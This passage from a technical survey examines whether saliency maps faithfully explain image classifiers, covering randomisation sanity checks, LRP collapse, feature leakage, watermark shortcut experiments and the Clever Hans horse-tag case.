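Condition 2 is very strict. The distractor has a hole wherever the mask kept a pixel, so the hole's position and shape must not depend on the label. This prevents the mask from encoding the label in its choice of pixels, but it also excludes many sensible masks. If the mask follows the outline of a horse, the hole is horse-shaped and reveals the label. The digit masks that serve as the correct answer for Hard MNIST have the same defect, since a hole shaped like a 7 shows that the digit was a 7.

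Encoding also limits where Theorem 1 applies, because the theorem requires a non-redundant signal and almost no image dataset would meet that requirement. If one pixel can meet condition 1 through a code, the smallest mask that has to meet only that condition is far smaller than the signal. Reading condition 1 as referring to the values of a fixed set of pixels would rule out such codes, but near-copies among the pixels would still violate the requirement.

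DiET's training has no term for condition 2. Both of its losses would be very low if f_v kept its predictions on full images but predicted "horse" for any image whose pixels were all blanked out except the top-left one. REAL-X avoids this by training its predictor on random masks. DiET trains only on its own optimised masks, which Bhalla and colleagues see as an advantage because tolerating random masks reduces accuracy. But DiET then lacks the protection against encoding that random masks provide.

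The results suggest that DiET did not end up with an arbitrary code, which would be very unlikely to produce an overlap of 0.821 with the noise patch. DiET's maps also generally did better than gradient-based maps when tested on the original network, which had never trained on the masks. On CelebA, masking the most important 80% of pixels lowered the DiET network's accuracy to 34%, about chance for three equally common classes, while masking the least important 80% left it at 96%.

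Bhalla and colleagues conclude from this last result that, for the DiET network, no pixels outside the signal contain information about the label. But DiET had trained the network to ignore those pixels. Condition 2 is about the label, not what this network uses, so testing it would require training a new classifier on the distractors alone.

### Which model does the map explain?

A DiET map explains the adapted network f_v, not the original f_b. The two networks made the same prediction for at least 99.5% of the full images in each dataset, but they could do so using different evidence. For example, a network that recognises horses by a watermark and one that recognises them by their legs agree on every photograph that contains both. DiET could even cause such a difference, because if f_b combined evidence from two monkeys, the training rewards f_v for making its prediction from only the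 one that the mask kept.

The X-ray experiment can test whether the adapted network still relies on the noise patch. Moving the patches to the pneumonia images made the original network wrong every time, so the adapted network should fail in the same way if it still relies on them.

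## Does the map change when the model changes?

DiET changes a network to explain it, but researchers can also change a network to test an explanation. Replacing a horse classifier's learned weights with random numbers erases everything it learned about horses, so a map that stays the same afterwards can't have depended on that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea, one that randomises the weights and one that randomises the labels.

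### Randomising weights and labels

The weight test starts with a trained network's map for one image. Adebayo and colleagues then randomise the last layer and recompute the map. They randomise the layer below it as well, recompute the map again, and continue down to the input, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a variant, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact.

The label test compares the maps of two networks, one trained on the real labels and one trained on shuffled labels. The second is trained until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It can only do this by memorising, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing.

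They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Spearman rank correlation measures whether the maps rank the pixels in the same order, and they computed it with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches. The last measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of the edges in each map. All four measures were close to zero between gradient maps and pure noise.

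The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and GuidedGrad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. For a network that estimated children's bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights. However, in *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in the original code that kept these maps identical when early layers were randomised. With their own code, the maps still didn't change when only the last layer was random, so the methods do fail, though less completely than it first appeared.

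The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the maps are compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The signs matter because they separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Grad-CAM passed the test, but this also depends on the measure, since its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as Guided Backpropagation's.

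### Why a random network can return an outline

As its last step, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the black background of an MNIST image therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, and only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero score. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation. When the researchers trained a network on random MNIST labels, maps computed with the final multiplication still showed structure from the input, while maps computed without it showed almost none.

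A convolution can produce an outline even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one filter over the image, sets negative results to zero (ReLU) and adds up the rest. A one-dimensional version is easy to calculate with a row of pixels that changes from bright (0.8) to dark (0.2) and a filter with the arbitrary weights −1, 0.5 and 0.6. On uniform areas, the filter gives a small positive result, which the ReLU lets through. At the two positions where the filter spans the edge, the result is negative and the ReLU blocks it. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the weights that reach it through unblocked positions.

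| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The gradient is the same in both uniform areas and changes only around the edge. The network is untrained and has no classes, so the highlighted edge can't be evidence for a label.

### Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the image

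This small network adds all its results with a positive sign. In a larger random network, later weights have both signs, so the outline tends to cancel out of the gradient. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that Guided Backpropagation prevents this cancellation.

They start with a layer of many random filters followed by random output weights. For an image patch y, the ReLU lets through the filters w for which w·y > 0. These filters all point partly in the direction of y, while their components in other directions cancel on average. If the weights have standard deviation c, the average over all filters, counting the blocked ones as zero, is

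E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖.

The average therefore looks like the patch itself. The ordinary gradient multiplies each filter by its output weight, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sum is noise. Guided Backpropagation sets the negative output weights to zero, so the sum is proportional to the patch, and adding up all the patches roughly restores the image. The class makes no difference because every class has random output weights with the same average.

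This requires small filters. For filters with 27 values (3 by 3 pixels in three colours), Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand are enough for an average error below 0.1. A fully connected layer would need far more, because its "patch" is the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a reduced image, a fully connected network gave a worse reconstruction than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

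The deconvolutional network method (DeconvNet) also discards negative signals in the backward pass, but it does not account for which filters the ReLU blocked in the forward pass. Without max-pooling, it returns noise from a random network. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window. That value usually comes from an unblocked filter, so max-pooling restores most of the missing information. DeconvNet then also recovers the image, though imperfectly, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this may cause the texture-like patterns in its maps.

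Training changes what Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet recover from an image. Trained filters block some patches, such as those without edges, so the maps of a trained VGG-16 show only part of the image. Nie and colleagues loaded its trained weights layer by layer and found that the convolutional layers did almost all of this filtering. Loading the final dense layers, which combine the evidence into class scores, changed the Guided Backpropagation map very little. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map greatly but barely affected the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps.

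### When later layers stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues found a related failure in methods that pass relevance backwards through a network. The z⁺ rule, a version of LRP, uses only positive contributions when it divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs. The shares for each layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and applying the product of these matrices to the output score gives the map.

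Suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. A passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below it and 30% to the second, and B passes 40% and 60%. The matrix is

Z = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6],

with a semicolon between the rows. To explain "cat", we put all the relevance on A in the top layer, and to explain "dog", we put it all on B. The table shows the share that reaches the first of two pixels.

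| Layers | Share when explaining "cat" | Share when explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.567 |
| 8 | 0.5715 | 0.5714 |

Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3. The product approaches a matrix with two identical columns, (4/7, 3/7). Such a matrix has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Whatever the top layers pass down, the result is a multiple of that vector, so only its size or sign can change. The software rescales a map before displaying it, so a change in size is invisible.

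In a real network, the matrices differ from layer to layer and from image to image. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices still approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. Real networks have a finite number of layers, and convolutions slow the convergence because each position mixes only with its neighbours, so measurements are needed to show whether the convergence matters in practice.

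They tested this on 200 images by starting the backward pass of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from pairs of random vectors. For most of the modified methods, the two results pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Maps for the correct class and for a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods without this problem. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

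PatternAttribution also failed, although it correctly gives the suppressor a score of zero in the linear two-feature problem. Its patterns are computed from the covariance of a layer's activations, so they tend towards the direction in which those activations vary most. Sixt and colleagues have no proof that this always leads to rank one, and their explanation relies on one set of patterns from VGG-16.

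Negative entries can prevent the collapse. The matrix [1 −1; 1 1] rotates every vector by 45 degrees and lengthens it, so the vectors for "cat" and "dog" stay perpendicular through any number of layers. Ordinary gradients contain negative entries and did not collapse. The basic LRP rule, which amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input in common ReLU networks, did not collapse either. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix, was the only modified method that did not collapse. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT collapsed too.

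The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, whose matrices can have negative entries. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a broader theory that includes it, based on how closely the maps align with the input.

### Patterns from the architecture

Some patterns in a map come from the spacing of the network's filters. The random network that Nie and colleagues used has filters 7 pixels wide that move 2 pixels at a time (a stride of 2). Along each dimension, pixels alternately fall under four filter positions and three, so in two dimensions each pixel falls under 16, 12 or 9. A backward pass adds one term for each position, so neighbouring pixels can get systematically different scores in a checkerboard pattern. A filter one pixel wide with a stride of 2 skips three pixels in four. Max-pooling over 2 by 2 windows sends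 the signal back to only one position in four, which also leaves a broken, grid-like pattern.

Coarse layers have the opposite effect. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell is 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. Linear interpolation turns a single active cell into a smooth peak 64 pixels across, which covers about 8% of the image. The peak's smooth edge comes from the interpolation, so it can't show where the evidence ends. Maps from a random network are just as smooth, which may partly explain why Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed high.

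Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found a different problem in vision transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, they reported that some tokens had unusually large norms, meaning that the numbers representing them had a large overall magnitude. These tokens appeared mostly in plain background areas, where the network had apparently reused them for internal calculations. They added extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. Networks trained with registers no longer put these calculations in the background tokens, and their attention maps were smoother.

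A bright background patch in an attention map may correctly show that the network used the token at that position. But the token can carry information from elsewhere in the image, so the patch of sky or wall beneath it may not be informative. The weight test is unlikely to reveal this. High-norm tokens develop during training, so the bright patches would probably disappear in a network with random weights, and the map would pass the test.

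*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) seeks a remedy that doesn't require retraining. It identifies the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and edits their activations while the network is running. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) examines whether the problem occurs across architectures. It counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers, then compares their similarity with that of the other tokens. The comparison is necessary because every model has a top 2%, whether or not those tokens are artefacts.

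### Objections to the randomisation tests

A similar map before and after randomisation doesn't always mean the method ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may too, so even a perfect method could return similar maps for both.

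They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map covered both.

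These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights, but they don't contradict the theory of Nie and colleagues. The baboon never mattered for any label, so the convolutional layers could learn to filter it out, and Guided Backpropagation reflects that filtering. A harder test would use a network that recognises both espressos and baboons, and generate a separate map for each. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye from a few examples.

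Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that noisy maps get excellent results on randomisation tests that measure similarity with SSIM. If two patches have the same average and we ignore SSIM's small constants, their SSIM is 2·cov(A,B)/(var(A) + var(B)). With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, it is 0.8. If we add independent noise with a variance of 1 to both maps, the covariance stays the same but the variances double, and SSIM falls to 0.4. The maps now appear more sensitive to randomisation, although the noise has only made them worse. The test therefore favours the ordinary gradient, which is very noisy in deep networks.

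Different measures can also lead to opposite conclusions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested a variant of LRP. The maps seemed unchanged by HOG similarity (about 0.99) and rank correlation (about 1.00), but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because Binder and colleagues criticised it, and uses HOG and the rank correlation of absolute scores. But absolute scores can hide a real change, as they did for Integrated Gradients.

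The order of randomisation also matters. Starting from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, so a good map should leave it dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay important after randomisation. Binder and colleagues consider two equal-sized groups of activations that feed into a neuron with random weights. If every activation in one group is at least three times as large as any in the other, and the stronger group contributes positively, the weaker group contributes more at most about 10% of the time. If the activations are ten times as large, that upper bound falls to about 3%.

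Sometimes a map hardly changes after a layer is randomised because the network's output hardly changes either. ResNets have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map also stayed largely the same, which is correct behaviour when the output has changed so little.

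Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scored regions of 1,000 photographs and measured the drop in the network's output. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test. The blurring test and the weight test measure different things, so this result doesn't refute the weight test. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map can find pixels that affect the output without distinguishing between classes. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model's behaviour changes, but they recommend using the weight test only to detect whether there is an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

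*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes for MPRT. Smooth MPRT averages over samples to reduce noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs neither a layer order nor a similarity measure. But added complexity may not reliably show that a map depends on what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation recovers more fine detail from a random VGG-16 than from a trained one, so its maps might also become more complex.

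### What passing and failing show

A method passes the weight test if its map depends on the weights, even if the map explains nothing useful. For example, a program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe both tests as necessary but not sufficient.

Passing this test also does not show that the highlighted region is informative about the label. In the two-feature problem, the gradient of x₁ − 1.01·x₂ passes because it changes whenever the weights change. It still gives the largest score to x₂, which carries 0 bits about either the label or the model's output. For the same reason, InputIBA's pass does not show that the regions it highlights are informative about the label.

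The label test adds less than its name suggests. Training on shuffled labels produces different weights, so a map can change for that reason alone. A map that doesn't change may still be correct. A network that has memorised the label "7" for a picture of a 0 still has to recognise that picture, and it may use the strokes of the 0 to do so. Those strokes then help predict the model's output, even though the shuffled labels are unrelated to the digits.

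A failed randomisation test is more informative when the randomisation clearly changes the network's output and several similarity measures agree that the map has stayed the same. The map then can't explain what the randomised layers contributed. If those layers include the last one, the map can't explain why the network chose one class over another, which makes it unsuitable for most debugging. The highlighted region may still be informative about the true label. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where small local features are predictive and the whole brain is affected, so a map that ignores later layers could still mark real signs of the disease.

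## Do maps tell informative features from conspicuous ones?

A map that changes with the network's weights may still highlight a feature, such as a bright logo or a sharp edge, only because it stands out. Researchers can rarely detect this in ordinary photographs, because the most informative thing in the picture, such as a horse, is often also the most conspicuous. Two research groups therefore made images in which they controlled where the information was.

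### A digit in one of two blocks

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with large gradients matter more for a prediction than pixels with small gradients. Each of their BlockMNIST images has a top block and a bottom block. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in either block.

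The patch carries no information about the label. It also carries practically none about the predicted class, because the trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy and blanking out the patch left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network highlighted both the patch and the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places that are informative in other images. To test this explanation, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of networks trained on it highlighted only the digit. When the team moved the digit to the bottom, the networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, so the networks had learned to recognise digits almost exclusively at the top.

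The gradient correctly reflects the network's sensitivity. If a digit can appear in either block, adding a few digit-like strokes to the patch may well change the class score. But a reader who uses the gradient to find which part of this image led to the answer would wrongly conclude that it was the patch.

Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion (which covers small squares of the image and records the change in output) all highlighted the patch too. For some images, LRP on the ResNet-18 highlighted only the patch. It still highlighted the patch when the digit was always at the top, so leakage can't fully explain why LRP highlights it.

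Adversarial training largely removed the problem. For each image, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the changed image. The gradients of networks trained this way highlighted the digit but not the patch.

### Why the gradient spreads to other places

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in a simplified dataset. In the simplest version of this dataset, each input x has ten numbers and its label y is +1 or −1. One of the first five numbers, chosen at random, equals y, and the other nine are 0. The network has one hidden layer with an unlimited number of neurons. Each neuron computes w·max(0, r·x + b), where r is its list of input weights, b its bias and w its output weight. The network's output f(x) is the average over all neurons.

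The proof uses an earlier result that if training a network of this kind converges, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin. The margin is the smallest value of y·f(x) over the dataset, when the squared weights and bias of each neuron add up to 1.

A network can classify these inputs with separate neurons for each of the five positions. The best network of this type has a margin of 0.071. Giving each neuron equal weights on all five positions produces a margin of 0.204. This margin is larger because every neuron responds to the signal wherever it is, whereas neurons for one position contribute nothing when the signal is in another.

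Shah and colleagues show that no network has a larger margin than the second type. On this dataset, the output of this type of network is proportional to the sum of the first five numbers, so its gradient has the same size at all five positions and is zero at the other five. The gradient correctly excludes the positions that never contain the signal, but it doesn't identify the one that contains it in this input. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way.

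Each of the first five numbers equals the label a fifth of the time, so on its own it carries an average of 0.2 bits about the label. All five therefore meet the association criterion. But when one of them is 0, it carries no information about that input's label, so a method can satisfy the statistical association property and still mark the wrong number.

Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem in this toy dataset, because it gives every empty position a score of zero. This doesn't work in BlockMNIST, where the patch also has bright lines.

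The toy dataset also suggests why adversarial training helps. If an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.35, they can lower the sum of the first five numbers from 1 to −0.75 when the label is +1, so the classifier with equal weights gives the wrong answer. Neurons that each respond to one position, and only to values above about a third, can withstand this attack. For an unaltered input, their gradient is non-zero only where the signal is.

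Shah and colleagues observed this pattern in an adversarially trained network, but their theoretical claim that training leads to such neurons is only a conjecture. The exact weights in the conjecture also need correcting, because they are proposed for shifts close to 0.5, but with five positions a classifier with those weights already fails at 0.4.

### Comparing the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels

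In real photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels are informative. Shah and colleagues therefore modified ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. Their version, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients in the original network.
2. Keep the top k% of pixels in each image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network on the result.
3. Do the same with the bottom k%.
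4. Subtract the second network's accuracy on similarly masked test images from the first's.

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

| Dataset and original network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), fully connected | positive | positive, by a larger amount |
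| Clothing (Fashion MNIST), fully connected | about the same as a random ranking | positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | negative when k is below about 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | negative when k is below about 40% | positive |

For three other architectures, the scores at k = 20% were roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points with ordinary training and about 15 with adversarial training.

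DiffROAR measures information about the true label that a new network can extract, so it is only indirect evidence about the original network. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume both networks learn the same features, and that the test is useless when every pixel is equally informative. The mask also differs between images, so its shape can encode the label, whether it keeps the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels. They found that replacing removed pixels with noise instead of zeros made no difference, but this doesn't rule out encoding, because the new network may still detect which pixels were removed.

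BlockMNIST is therefore stronger evidence of leakage than the negative scores on photographs. Adversarial training produces a different network, so it can't be used to explain an existing one. In these experiments, the new network was also less accurate on ordinary images.

### A watermark with three roles

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset with a pale, translucent watermark near the top of some images:

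- Predictive: the watermark is on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs.
- Balanced: it is on 50% of each, so it carries no information about the label on its own.
- No watermark: it never appears during training.

The team trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points per split, and tested every network on all three versions. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random dog photograph gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph.

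| Training images | Predictive test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row relied on the watermark as a shortcut, since their performance dropped sharply when the watermark stopped predicting the class. A good map should distinguish these networks from those in the second row.

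To test this, Clark and colleagues took test photographs without a watermark, made a watermarked copy of each, and computed maps for both versions. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark by the average for the whole image, ignoring the signs of the scores. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means it receives 24% of the total importance.

The next table shows the average ratio for watermarked images. Deconvolution is the DeconvNet method. Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values by multiplying averaged gradients by the input's difference from a baseline. LRP-ε is the basic LRP rule with a small constant for stability, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately. The last two rows don't use a network. One uses a Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours, and the other uses the pixel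 values as the map.

| Method | Predictive training | Balanced training | No watermark in training | Variation explained by watermark presence | Variation explained by predictive or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
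| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39% | 0% |
| Pixel values | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 51% | 0% |

For images without the watermark, the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and training set. Maps therefore highlighted the watermark whenever it was there, whether or not it had predicted the class during training. Results were similar when the watermark was in a random position.

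In the predictive version, 80% of the photographs without a watermark show cats, so a missing watermark indicates "cat" as strongly as a visible one indicates "dog". The watermark was always in the same position in the main experiment, so a network could have learned to check there. But in images without a watermark, the maps gave that position about average importance.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mainly on conspicuous features of the test image and hardly at all on what the network learned. The 2% to 3% in the last column somewhat understates the effect of training, because it pools watermarked and unmarked images, and the training set made little difference to the unmarked ones. The published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked images alone, the difference between predictive and balanced training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. Importance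 was also consistently higher after predictive training, but the two groups overlap so much that a person who sees one map from one network can't tell from the watermark's brightness which kind of training the network had.

### Bright pixels score higher by construction

The team then reversed the encoding of the images, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures showed the same scenes, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained on watermarked images. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the area's importance.

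The reversal occurs because all three methods in effect multiply a gradient by the input or by the input's difference from a baseline, which was zero here. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9, a dark fur pixel has a brightness of 0.3, and the network is equally sensitive to both. The watermark pixel then scores three times as high as the fur pixel. With the encoding reversed, the values are 0.1 and 0.7, so the fur pixel scores seven times as high as the watermark pixel.

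This also qualifies the comparison with an edge detector. The maps in *Feature salience* looked much like the Laplace filter's, but reversing the encoding doesn't change the size of that filter's output. Pixel values must therefore matter more than edges for the three methods that multiply by the input.

A reasonable defence of these methods is that a baseline of zero means black in the original files and white in the reversed ones. One map therefore compares the image with a black one, and the other compares it with a white one. Both maps may be correct, but few people who look at a heat map know which comparison it makes.

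A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs, half of animals and half of vehicles, and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the predictive version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline version, all the photographs had the same distribution of lightness. The AUROC of the networks trained on the predictive version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images, which shows that they relied on lightness.

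The team measured how much importance the maps assigned to lightness relative to the average of the three channels. In the predictive version, dark and bright images are equally informative, so both should raise the importance of lightness. For every method except Deconvolution, bright images raised it and dark images lowered it, whichever version the network had trained on. Darkening cut the average lightness from about 0.5 to 0.33 and brightening raised it to 0.67, so multiplying by the input is enough to produce this kind of difference.

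Deconvolution gave the expected result. It raised the importance of lightness for both dark and bright images after predictive training, and showed no noticeable difference between them after balanced or baseline training. This is surprising because deconvolution can partly reconstruct an image from a random network. So a method may do well on one controlled test and badly on another.

### How far the watermark result reaches

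Maps gave the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without it, but this may be partly correct. These networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 on unmarked images to 0.87 on balanced ones, so the watermark affected their output. It fell further, to 0.85, on the predictive images, where most dogs have the watermark and most cats don't, as would happen if the unfamiliar watermark pushed the output towards "cat". A map that highlights the watermark could then describe the model accurately, even though the watermark carried no information about the label in training.

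The balanced networks are a better test because the watermark hardly affected their AUROC, but they may have used it as a suppressor. For example, where the translucent logo covers an ear, a good network would correct for the logo to recognise the ear. Clark and colleagues expected suppression to produce more importance for the watermark after balanced training than after training without a watermark, and they found the opposite. So suppression isn't the main cause overall, but the balanced networks may still have used the watermark. In principle, the maps could highlight it for a different reason in each of the three cases. The reversed encoding is harder to explain this way because the picture and the classification task stayed the same.

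Ignoring the scores' signs may also have concealed differences. After predictive training, the watermark's pixels might mostly count towards "dog", while after balanced training, positive and negative scores might cancel out. Both patterns can have the same total absolute score. Signs made a large difference to Integrated Gradients in the randomisation tests, so the comparison would be worth repeating with signed scores.

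The study covers five methods on small convolutional networks. Clark and colleagues kept the methods at their default settings because a user normally doesn't know the right answer to tune them towards. They also didn't control the information in the animals themselves, so a cat's face may still have received more importance than the watermark.

They tested no information bottleneck or learned selector. The results don't carry over directly, because these methods penalise every feature they keep, which favours dropping a balanced watermark. A suppressor could still be kept if it improved prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. IBA might also give a watermark a high score if it produced unusual activations. Testing these methods on the same three datasets could settle this.

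Earlier work suggests that the problem isn't limited to methods that multiply by the input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In some training sets, they tied one class to a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They called a network "spurious" if adding the signal to images of other classes switched the prediction to the tied class more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it did so less than 10% of the time.

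The researchers tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. These methods could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur, which is informative but not conspicuous. They were also prone to false alarms, with maps indicating that a normal network relied on the signal.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw another kind of explanation or none. When participants didn't know about the possible shortcut, none of the explanations helped them detect it. The researchers found evidence that only one method helped when participants did know, and only for visible signals. That method measures how strongly the model responds to a concept the user has named, such as "stripes".

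*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The two positions are partly compatible. Clark and colleagues found a small but consistent difference after predictive training, which could be enough for a statistical comparison of many maps from both kinds of network. Someone who has only the suspect network can't make that comparison.

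### The watermark on the horse photographs

The horse and watermark example has a real precedent. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag in a corner, which nobody had noticed. One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small image patches statistically, and the other was a deep neural network. Both were highly accurate on horses. In the published example, the Fisher vector classifier's LRP map focused on the tag, while the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider.

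This case is the standard example of a heat map that exposes a shortcut. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that, in the extreme case, explanations can reveal the problem from a single test image. The results in *Feature salience* weaken that claim, because an LRP map can also highlight a watermark that never predicted the class.

The finding still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, but hardly affected the deep network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are direct evidence that the tag influenced that classifier's output. The map suggested what to edit, but the evidence would be just as convincing without it.

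The two maps differ even though both classifiers received the same photograph with the same tag, which is also some evidence that conspicuousness is not the only cause. But the classifiers have very different structures and need different LRP rules, which could also explain the difference. A cleaner comparison would use two Fisher vector classifiers, one trained on the original photographs and one on a version in which the tag was equally common in every class.

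The same question arises when researchers compare maps across a whole dataset. SpRAy, a method developed by Lapuschkin and colleagues, sorts the LRP maps for one class into groups of similar maps. For the Fisher vector classifier, it found four groups of horse pictures. The maps highlighted horses and riders in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. If maps tend to highlight conspicuous objects whether or not the classifier uses them, some groups could reflect what the photographs contain instead of how the classifier works.

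Editing the images can again distinguish these possibilities. SpRAy also flagged the borders of aeroplane pictures, where software had added padding to make the images square. When the team changed the type of padding, the deep network's output changed strongly, which confirmed that the padding mattered.

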